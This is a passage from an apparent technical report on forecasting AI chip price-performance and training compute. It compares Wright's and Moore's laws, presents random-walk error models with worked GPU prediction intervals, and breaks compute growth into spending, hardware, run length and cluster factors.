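The values of a ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 across the laws, and those of b from 0.024 to 0.028. For a forecast ten years ahead, the lowest values give a typical error of a factor of 1.4 and the highest a factor of 1.7. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew faster with the length of the forecast, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short range.

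The two laws with an extra input did badly. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus model from the comparison because it overfitted, matching past data well but making large, erratic errors on later data. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen model's errors grew fastest, which they also attribute to overfitting. Cumulative production and time usually rise together, so a forecaster with only a short series can't tell how much of the fall in cost to attribute to each.

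Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The product is therefore a better guide to the likely error than the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law.

Nagy and colleagues' hindcast also favored Wright's law by using the production that actually followed, whereas someone forecasting the cost of chips in 2035 has to forecast chip production as well. The law's narrow lead could easily disappear once errors in the production forecast are included. But the database had too few cases where production stopped growing exponentially, and Wright's law could prove much better in those cases.

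### Why the two laws make the same mistakes

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database, with a different statistical method. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, and started each forecast from the latest known cost instead of a fitted line. They used six years of data at a time and forecast up to twenty years ahead, again with the actual production figures. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

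They explain the similarity by showing that cumulative production is much smoother than annual production. A bad year cuts annual output but still adds to the total. If annual production grows at an average rate g and its growth rate varies with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation for cumulative production is about

σ × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh(g/2) lies between 0 and 1. For DRAM, the growth of annual production had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. The formula gives 0.14 for cumulative production, close to the measured 0.13. A series this smooth is hard to tell apart from a steady time trend.

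If Sahal's equivalence holds, the rate at which cost fell divided by the rate at which cumulative production grew should equal the w from a direct fit of Wright's law. The table uses estimates from Lafond and colleagues, converted to annual percentages.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | w from Sahal's formula | w from direct fit | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
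| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |

The match is good except for laser diodes, whose production growth was very uneven. A learning rate of 20% is a poor default for hardware, since three of the four hardware technologies in the table had rates about twice as high.

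Some evidence clearly favours one model over the other. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found experience curves vastly better than a time trend. They also cite work by Magee and colleagues on fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by annual patent output, did not grow exponentially. This result favours Moore's law.

### Whether production causes progress

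A planner who only wants to forecast next year's price can use Wright's law without knowing why it works. The cause matters more to a government considering a production subsidy, or to a company that wants to know how a fall in demand would affect prices. Wright's law is often taken as evidence of learning by doing, in which workers and engineers improve a process by repeating it. However, causation can also run from price to production, since a product that gets cheaper for unrelated reasons sells more and would also show an experience curve.

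The economist William Nordhaus criticised learning models in a 2009 paper because it is hard to separate learning from improvement that would have happened anyway. A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose cost falls at a rate h for reasons unrelated to production, plus r for each unit of production growth:

rate of cost decline = h + r × g

An analyst who ignores h and divides the whole decline by g gets

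estimated w = r + h / g

The estimate is too high by h/g. It fits past data perfectly as long as g stays constant, but it overstates how much costs would respond to a change in production.

The Second World War helps with this problem because governments ordered military products for reasons that had little to do with price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used a large wartime dataset in which production, cumulative production and time were only weakly correlated. They found that experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki studied wartime American aircraft production and found that government orders raised productivity, mostly in plants already short of capacity.

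This is fairly good evidence that production can lower costs, and also that Wright's law in its pure form overstates its effect. It is less clear how far the law applies to chips. A wartime factory could learn a lot by building the same aircraft thousands of times, whereas much of the progress in AI chips comes from new designs. Production can still help pay for those designs. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued that experience matters because it leads a company to expect more future output, which gives it more reason to spend on research.

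### A rough experience curve for AI chips

There seems to be no published experience curve for AI chips, but existing estimates are enough for a rough one. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Sahal's formula then gives

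w = ln 1.49 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.33

or a learning rate of about 21%. This is close to the classic 20%, but the agreement doesn't mean much, because the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst counts production. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year, so the number of chips has grown only about 2.1 times a year. Counting chips instead of computing capacity raises the learning rate to about 32%.

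Counting capacity also puts the same improvement on both sides of the equation. Capacity bought equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so a better chip raises cumulative production even if nobody learns anything from making it. If spending grows at a continuous rate s, Wright's law implies that performance per dollar grows at

s × w / (1 − w)

With a w of 0.33, performance per dollar grows about half as fast as spending. The formula breaks down as w approaches 1. If w is above 1, performance per dollar would reach infinity at a finite date even with constant spending, as it does under Nagy and colleagues' power function.

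A panellist at a Milken Institute (2026) conference said that the combined costs of AI hardware and software were falling by 54% per cumulative doubling, which corresponds to a w of 1.12, within this range. The panellist described the quantity being doubled only as "data per unit of a computing power", and the figure can't be checked without a clearer definition. Because it includes software, it also shouldn't be used to forecast the price of chips.

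Production before the data begin is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's price-performance series starts in 2023 because earlier sales records are sparse. Its quarterly figures imply that annual sales of computing capacity rose by a factor of 3.8 in 2024 and 3.1 in 2025. If nobody had bought any AI chips before 2023, cumulative capacity would have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, giving a learning rate of 18%. If total sales before 2023 had equalled those of 2023, the factor would have been 3.0 and the learning rate 22%. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing production by dividing output in the first recorded year by its growth rate, but they say this method is largely untested.

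The product cycle is a bigger problem. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Cumulative capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 in each year, which would make the learning rate 11% for the first change and 31% for the second. The arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can explain this difference, but production growth can't, since sales grew more slowly in the second year.

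Because the series consists largely of sale prices, a change in Nvidia's profit margin would also look like a change in learning. Prices also depend on the cost of parts, and memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory makers also supply phones and ordinary computers, so the number of AI chips sold is probably a poor guide to what memory will cost.

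Despite these weaknesses, AI chips may become a useful test of the two laws, because their production growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, newly added capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The table below gives the doubling time of performance per dollar at different rates of production growth. The last column assumes that half of the past improvement came from production and half would have happened anyway, roughly the split in the wartime data.

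| Growth of cumulative capacity | Constant doubling time | Wright's law | Half from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

If growth stays near 2.5 times a year, the models differ by less than the uncertainty in the original estimate, whose 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. But if growth is 1.5 times a year, performance per dollar would rise 54-fold over ten years with a constant doubling time, 14-fold if half the improvement came from production, and 4-fold under Wright's law.

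A forecaster who uses Wright's law therefore has to justify a production forecast, which may be harder to make than a price forecast. In their forecast of solar panel prices, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37% a year, although most published forecasts expected that growth to slow. Wright's and Moore's laws gave nearly identical prices on that assumption. They concluded that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate when production grows at a steady rate. Wright's law is worth the extra work when the forecaster has a specific reason to expect production growth to change, such as a limit on electricity supply or a fall in chip spending.

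## How forecast error grows with the length of the forecast

A growth model can fit past progress closely and still forecast future progress poorly. The estimated growth rate may be wrong, and even if it is right, progress in the coming years may be faster or slower than average. Both errors grow with the length of the forecast, so a doubling time accurate enough for next year's purchases may be of little use in a ten-year plan.

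### The effect of a wrong doubling time

Suppose two forecasters start from the same value but use different doubling times, T1 and T2. After h years their forecasts differ by a factor of

2^(h/T1 − h/T2)

The exponent is the number of extra doublings in the faster forecast. It grows in proportion to h, so the factor itself grows exponentially.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Gain after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
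|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 years | Huang's law, 25 times in five years | 25 | 625 | 390,000 | 10.7 |
| 1.7 years | AI chip sales, 2023 to 2025 | 7.7 | 59 | 3,500 | 16.9 |
| 2 years | Moore's law | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | 19.9 |
| 2.07 years | GPUs used in machine learning | 5.3 | 28 | 810 | 20.6 |
| 2.46 years | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 4.1 | 17 | 280 | 24.5 |
| 2.95 years | best-value GPU each month | 3.2 | 10.5 | 110 | 29.4 |

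Unlike the other four rates, Huang's and Moore's laws don't describe performance per dollar. Epoch AI compares most of the six rates in the same way, treating Moore's law as a doubling of speed every two years, but warns that the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

A forecaster can calculate when a disagreement about the rate starts to matter. Two forecasts are a factor of two apart after

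1 / (1/T1 − 1/T2)

years. For doubling times of 2.07 and 2.46 years this takes 13 years, so someone planning three years ahead can use either. For 1.7 and 2.46 years it takes five and a half, and for Huang's law and 2.46 years it takes less than two.

Published estimates of a single quantity can also differ widely. Epoch AI lists two earlier doubling times for the FP32 speed per dollar of GPUs, 1.5 years from the Median Group and 4.4 years from Bergal. Over ten years, growth at these rates would multiply speed per dollar by about 102 and 4.8, respectively. Epoch AI found problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected.

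The same percentage error in the doubling time causes a larger forecast error when progress is fast, because the forecast contains more doublings. If the true doubling time is 2.46 years, an estimate that is 10% too short makes a ten-year forecast 37% too high. At the rate of Huang's law, the same 10% error makes the forecast about twice as high as it should be.

### Errors in values and errors in dates

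The time hardware takes to reach a given level, like the time it takes to reach a physical limit, is T × log2(F) years, where T is the doubling time in years and F is the required gain. It therefore grows only in proportion to T. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, or 20.6, 24.5 or 29.4 years at doubling times of 2.07, 2.46 or 2.95 years, so the slowest rate takes 43% longer than the fastest. But after 24.5 years, when the middle forecast reaches 1,000 times the starting level, the other two reach about 3,700 and 320 times that level, almost a twelvefold difference.

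A forecast stated as a date can therefore look more reliable than one stated as a value, although the uncertainty about the growth rate is the same. The choice between them should depend on what the forecast is for. A regulator who wants to know when a cheap machine will cross a computing threshold needs a date, while a company estimating how much computing a fixed budget will buy in 2036 needs a value and has to accept the wider range.

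Unlike an error in the rate, an error in the starting level changes every later value by the same factor. If today's figure is double the true one, every later value is also doubled, and the forecast reaches each level one doubling time too early. This could be serious in a two-year forecast, but it matters less over twenty years, when an error in the rate usually has a much larger effect.

Dates are a poor way to state a forecast when growth might be very slow. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would take about 120 years. If growth might stop altogether, the range of possible dates has no upper limit.

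### Fixed lines and random walks

The usual log-linear fit treats progress as a fixed line with scatter around it:

ln P(t) = a + β × t + e(t)

Here e(t) is the error in year t, and it has no effect on later years. A bad year leaves performance below the line, but later years are still forecast to fall on it. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a university teaching note, shows that if the forecaster knows a and β exactly, the prediction interval is equally wide one year ahead and fifty years ahead. According to the note, most economists find such intervals too optimistic, especially for long forecasts.

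Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

ln P(t) = ln P(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is the previous year's value plus an average change μ (the drift) and a random shock n(t). Each shock stays in the series permanently, so after τ years the total error contains τ shocks. Because independent shocks partly cancel, their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of τ. Farmer and Lafond apply this model to costs, which fall, but the same equation works for performance per dollar with the sign of μ reversed.

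Suppose the standard deviation of e(t) or n(t) is 0.234, and the forecaster knows the fixed line or the random walk's drift exactly. With the fixed line, the 95% range is a factor of 1.6 either way at every horizon. With the random walk, it is a factor of 1.6 either way after one year and 4.3 after ten.

The two models differ in what they predict after a setback. After the 2011 floods in Thailand, a fixed trend line implied that disk prices would return to the old trend, while a random walk implied that they would fall at the old rate from their new, higher level. A real series can behave partly like each, and most hardware series are too short for a statistical test to tell the two models apart. Farmer and Lafond's series were also too short, but they found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

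The model also changes the central forecast. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, whereas a fixed-line forecast starts from the fitted line. The random walk also estimates the growth rate differently, using the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or about 40% a year, compared with 49% for the fitted line. Over ten years, 40% a year gives a 29-fold gain and 49% gives 54-fold. Using only two values makes the estimate sensitive to where the series starts and stops, especially in a series this short.

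*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, describes models of the random-walk type as safer for long forecasts. A fixed line assumes that its slope will never change, whereas the drift of a random walk is only the average past growth. The advice is sensible but can be too reassuring, because Farmer and Lafond's formula still assumes one constant drift. It therefore allows for a run of bad years but not for a lasting change in the underlying rate.

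### The error formula

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ the horizon in years. The variance of the forecast error in ln P is

K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift. An estimate from m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history, and at longer horizons uncertainty about the drift contributes more than future shocks.

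The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, so the error follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For a 95% range, the forecaster multiplies K√A by 2.14 when m is 15 and by 2.78 when m is 5, instead of the usual 1.96.

Yearly shocks may not be independent. Good years often follow good years, perhaps partly because many cost series are annual averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes correlated. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting each shock carry over into the next year, with a parameter θ that sets how much of it does. A then gives way to A*/(1 + θ²), where

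A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × A

For long horizons and long histories, Lafond and colleagues use a simplified adjustment that multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, this factor is about 1.9, which makes the range about 38% wider on a logarithmic scale.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the database that Nagy and colleagues had used, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they went back to every possible past year, estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This hindcast gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as beer and transistors.

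The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the version without autocorrelation implied. Farmer and Lafond found that an autocorrelation parameter of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. They simulated many artificial datasets of the same size to check that the match wasn't luck, because overlapping forecasts make ordinary significance tests unreliable. The simulations were consistent with θ = 0.63 and ruled out θ = 0.

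The value of θ is uncertain. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only 0.25, which the simulations also rejected. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors, so it probably also reflects errors the model makes for other reasons, such as drifts that change over time. Lafond and colleagues later used 0.23 in a similar forecast of solar panel prices. The higher value seems better for a prediction interval, which should cover the errors forecasters actually make, whatever their cause.

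Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the history from 4 to 16 yearly changes, which is a reason to prefer long series when forecasting hardware. In their forecasts of more than eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this.

The hindcast may also make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known that nuclear power, one of the 13 technologies they left out, would get more expensive.

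*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests the approach on newer data, combining a random walk with Wright's law to forecast turbine costs. The forecasts tended to be higher than the actual costs, but a comparison with 500 simulated random walks found no significant difference from an ideal model.

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three kinds of hardware show how much the noise varies. The last column gives the result of applying their formula, without autocorrelation, to all the yearly changes in each series.

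| Technology | Years of data | Time for cost to halve | Yearly noise K | θ | 95% range after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 0.24 | 0.19 | factor of 6 either way |
| DRAM | 37 | 1.5 years | 0.38 | 0.14 | factor of 16 either way |
| Hard disks | 20 | 1.2 years | 0.32 | −0.15 | factor of 14 either way |

Transistor costs fell nearly as fast as disk costs but much more steadily. Their noise of 0.24 means that a typical year differed from the average by about 27%, compared with 46% for DRAM.

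Kryder's eleven-year forecast of disk capacity was too high by a factor of about 12. With the noise in disk costs, the formula gives a 95% range over eleven years that runs from about one-sixteenth of the forecast to 16 times the forecast. Costs and capacity are different measures, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a miss of this size was unlikely but not extraordinary. The forecast would have been much more useful if it had included such a range.

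### An illustration for GPUs

The following calculation is an illustration, since nobody seems to have published a yearly series of GPU price-performance long enough to measure its noise. It uses Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, which implies a drift of ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.282 a year. The data run from 2006 to 2021, so m is 15. The noise comes from a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across their technologies, in which faster progress goes with larger shocks:

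K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.282 = 0.234

For a ten-year forecast:

- median gain: 2^(10/2.46) ≈ 17
- A: 10 + 100/15 = 16.7
- standard deviation of ln P: 0.234 × √16.7 = 0.96
- 95% range: a factor of e^(2.14 × 0.96), or about 7.8, either way

The gain should therefore be between about 2 and 130 times. The next table compares this with the range due to uncertainty in the fitted rate alone. That second range uses the ends of Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 2.24 and 2.72 years.

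| Horizon | Median gain | Fitted rate alone | Random walk | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.29 to 1.36 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 5 years | 4.1 | 3.6 to 4.7 | 1.1 to 15 | 0.8 to 22 |
| 10 years | 17 | 13 to 22 | 2 to 130 | 1.1 to 260 |
| 20 years | 280 | 160 to 490 | 9 to 8,600 | 3 to 29,000 |

The range of 13 to 22 is so much narrower because it includes only the uncertainty in the slope of a line fitted to data on 470 GPUs, assuming that the line continues and that the GPUs are independent measurements. It leaves out future shocks, which alone would give a range of about 4 to 71 even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

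The past rate is also much less certain under the random walk. The standard error for the drift is 0.234/√15, or 0.060 a year, more than four times the 0.014 implied by Epoch AI's interval. Measuring more GPUs in the same fifteen years would give a more precise estimate of where the market stood each year, but it wouldn't add any years. If a few of those years were unusually good, all the GPUs on sale would have benefited.

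In this example, the choice among the slower doubling times matters less than the shocks. The chance of beating the 32-fold gain from a two-year doubling time is about one in four, and the chance of falling short of the 10.5-fold gain from a 2.95-year doubling time is nearly one in three. The chance of reaching the 59-fold gain implied by recent chip sales is about one in ten, but the chance of reaching Huang's 625-fold gain is only about one in a thousand.

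The mean gain is higher than the median of 17, because the range extends much further above 17 than below it. If errors in ln P are normally distributed, the mean is about 26. Someone adding up expected computing capacity across many projects would want the mean, but the mean depends heavily on the estimate of K and on rare, very large gains. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly for this reason.

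The noise estimate, borrowed from other technologies, is the weakest part of the calculation. None of the 53 technologies had a drift between 0.12 and 0.36 a year, so the GPU value of 0.282 falls in a gap between 48 slow technologies and five fast ones. Farmer and Lafond's alternative curve through the same points gives a noise of 0.20, which narrows the range to about 3 to 100. Transistors had only about 60% of the noise that the straight line predicts for their rate. If the same were true of GPUs, K would be 0.14 and the range 5 to 57.

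Recent sales, by contrast, seem consistent with the straight line. The yearly gains of 23% and 91% in Epoch AI's sales data have a standard deviation of 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, and the line predicts about 0.34 for progress at that average pace. However, two yearly changes are too few to test the line properly.

Autocorrelation could also widen or narrow the range. Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63 widens it to about 1 to 260, though their adjustment is only approximate for a history as short as fifteen years. But when buyers switch to a new generation of chips, a year of slow growth may follow a year of fast growth, and the shocks would partly cancel. With the value of −0.15 estimated for disks, the range would be about 3 to 98.

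A lasting change in the growth rate is harder to include in the interval. A break like the one in Koomey's law makes a ten-year forecast too high by a factor of almost six, which is within the factor of 7.8 that the illustrative interval allows. Over twenty years, the same break makes the forecast too high by a factor of 33, just beyond the interval's factor of 31, even without any shocks. The interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who has specific evidence of an approaching limit should give more weight to the lower half.

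A short history makes forecast errors larger. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval that corresponds to ten-year gains of about 20 to 140 times. Its three years of data contain only two changes between calendar years. With m = 2 and a noise of 0.33, the random walk gives a 95% range of 0.4 to nearly 9,000 times for the same ten-year gain, even when the noise is treated as known.

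## From a hardware trend to a projection of total compute

Most people who forecast price-performance need the forecast for a larger calculation, such as estimating how much computing the biggest AI training run of 2030 will use. That amount also depends on how much companies spend, how well they use their chips and how long they run them. A large error in the hardware forecast can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the other factors.

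### The factors in a training run

The compute of a training run is the number of operations it performs from start to finish:

compute = spending × price-performance × utilisation × time

Spending is the purchase price of the hardware in dollars, and time is the length of the run in seconds.

Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, was the largest known in March 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that its 200,000 chips and supporting hardware cost $7 billion and reach 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, or about 2.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. With their assumed utilisation of 40%, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

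(7 × 10^9) × (2.9 × 10^10) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is a logarithmic growth rate of ln 5, or 1.61. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, it contributes ln 1.3, or 0.26, about a sixth of the total. If it grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, it contributes 0.40, about a quarter of the total.

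The higher rate, 49% a year, comes from chip sales, and the lower one comes from clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A 2.5-year doubling time also gives roughly this rate.

The table divides the fivefold growth among its causes. It uses an estimate, cited by Pilz and colleagues, that the largest training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, and attributes the remaining growth to spending and utilisation.

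| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth | Growth per year, slower hardware | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 25% | 1.3 times | 16% |
| Length of run | 1.4 times | 21% | 1.4 times | 21% |
| Spending and utilisation | 2.4 times | 54% | 2.7 times | 63% |

Spending here means the price of the whole cluster. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training is rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, but that cost is usually calculated from the share of the hardware's life that a run uses, so it already rises with the length of the run. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives an annual growth factor of 1.43 in operations per dollar, which is between the two hardware rates. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 for longer runs and by 1.49 for better chips would count the length of the run twice and give an annual growth factor of 7.3.

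### How a hardware error reaches the total

If compute grows 5 times a year, it grows about 3,100 times in five years. If price-performance grows 1.3 times a year instead of 1.49, and nothing else changes, compute grows 4.4 times a year and about 1,600 times in five years. The choice of hardware rate therefore changes the five-year projection about twofold. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, or about 1,000 to 7,800 times in five years.

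Even the twofold difference appears only if the forecaster predicts spending separately, such as from company budgets. If the forecaster instead divides the past growth of compute by the past growth of price-performance, the other factors grew by a factor of 3.4 a year with the faster hardware rate, or 3.8 with the slower one. Multiplying by the hardware rate gives 5 in both cases, so an error in that rate affects the projection only if one of the trends changes.

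Growth in spending is the most likely to change. If it continued at 3.5 times a year, a $1 billion training run would be followed five years later by one costing more than $500 billion. Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Its *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders will want to see returns.

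The next table shows what happens if the other factors slow down or stop growing.

| Growth of all other factors | Price-performance | Gain after five years | Years to a thousandfold gain | Hardware's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times a year | 1.49 times a year | 3,100 | 4.3 | 25% |
| 3.4 times a year | 1.3 times a year | 1,600 | 4.7 | 18% |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.49 times a year | 56 | 8.6 | 50% |
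| 1.5 times a year | 1.3 times a year | 28 | 10.3 | 39% |
| none | 1.49 times a year | 7.3 | 17 | 100% |
| none | 1.3 times a year | 3.7 | 26 | 100% |

In every case, the faster hardware rate gives twice the five-year gain of the slower one. The slower rate delays a thousandfold gain by about five months while spending grows quickly, but by nine years once the other factors stop growing. To forecast when training compute will reach some level, a forecaster therefore needs a good hardware model mainly for the period after the spending boom.

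Training runs will probably stop getting longer too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, and describes longer runs as unlikely under current conditions. Without the yearly factor of 1.4 from longer runs, compute grows 3.6 times a year instead of 5. After five years, this makes compute 5.4 times lower, a larger difference than switching between the two hardware rates makes.

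The largest AI companies also may not be able to keep outgrowing everyone else. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to add compute faster than the world as a whole during 2026, but they may hold a much larger share of the world's total within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how quickly the industry produces new capacity.

### Clusters

A cluster's performance can be calculated as the number of chips times the speed of each chip, as the hardware cost times speed per dollar, or as the power supply times speed per watt. Pilz and colleagues' data allow all three calculations for the 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up.

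| Resource | Growth of the resource | Speed per unit of the resource | Hardware's share of performance growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6 times a year | 1.6 times a year | 51% |
| Dollars | 1.9 times a year | 1.3 times a year | 30% |
| Watts | 2.0 times a year | 1.34 times a year | 32% |

The factors in the last row multiply to 2.7 rather than the measured 2.5. Elsewhere, Pilz and colleagues describe power as growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, doubling every 13 months, which fits the measured figure better.

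Counting chips makes hardware progress look more important than counting dollars or watts does, because newer chips also cost more and use more power, which accounts for part of their extra speed. A projection should be based on the resource that will run out first, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be power.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" (Pilz et al., 2025) extends its trends to June 2030, when the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion, draw 9 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The paper calls the number of chips and the spending plausible. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production, depending on how fast production grows. The paper doubts that one site could get 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, but considers 2 gigawatts in 2028 feasible. If a cluster stayed at 2 gigawatts after that, only better efficiency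 could make it faster. Efficiency growth of 1.34 times a year would raise its performance from 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2028 to about 5 × 10^21 in 2030, a quarter of the projection for that year.

Companies could get around a limit on one site by training across several. The size of the largest cluster would then be less useful for estimating the size of the largest training run.

The projection also assumes that speed per chip keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, while the broader Epoch AI trend for 16-bit speed is a factor of 1.38. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to leading clusters using the best chips rather than average ones. Their explanation is reasonable, and the 1.6 agrees with Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Using the slower rate with the same number of chips would halve the 2030 projection.

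### Installed compute

The growth of installed compute depends on the capacity sold each year, which is spending times price-performance. Epoch AI's sales table gives both. Its quarterly figures add up to spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars.

| Change | Spending | Performance per dollar | Capacity sold | Hardware's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
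| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times | 16% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times | 57% |

Within a year, hardware went from a minor factor in capacity growth to a larger one than spending. Spending growth slowed just as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so capacity kept growing at nearly the same pace. A forecaster who looked only at total capacity would have missed both changes. The 57% is probably somewhat too high, because the series seems to rate one of the Blackwell chips at its favourable 4-bit speed.

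Installed compute responds slowly to a change in annual sales. Suppose sales of new capacity have grown 2.5 times a year for a long time, and then spending stops growing while price-performance keeps improving. Ignoring retirements, installed compute would rise about 13-fold over the next five years if price-performance grew 1.49 times a year, and 8-fold if it grew 1.3 times a year. These results differ by only a factor of 1.6 because both totals still include the chips bought before spending levelled off. If sales had kept growing 2.5 times a year, installed compute would have risen almost 100-fold.

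Projected totals, like doubling times, depend on which years the data cover. Epoch AI found that installed computing capacity from Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, but it estimates a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 for all major chip designers. Over five years, these rates would multiply capacity by about 64 and 390, respectively. The higher estimate covers more companies, but its data also start just before the surge in sales that followed ChatGPT's release.

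### Counting number formats twice

A forecaster can count the gain from smaller number formats more than once. Suppose they fit a trend to chip speeds that switch from 16-bit to 8-bit halfway through the series. The trend already includes the gain from that switch, so multiplying the projection by two because developers are moving to 8-bit training would count it again.

The same mistake is harder to see in utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit speed. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the total is about 3 × 10^22. Multiplying this by a utilisation of 40% measured against 16-bit peaks would give about twice what the chips would achieve, because 40% of a 16-bit peak is only about 20% of an 8-bit peak.

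Estimates of training compute usually count each addition or multiplication once, however many bits it uses. Their growth therefore already includes the gains from switching formats, and a projection that extends it should not add them again. Epoch AI's 49% rate for price-performance, by contrast, adjusts for the number of bits, so it includes little of the gain from switching to smaller formats. Someone who uses this rate to project a count of operations would have to add the gain from any further switch, and would need a reason to expect one.

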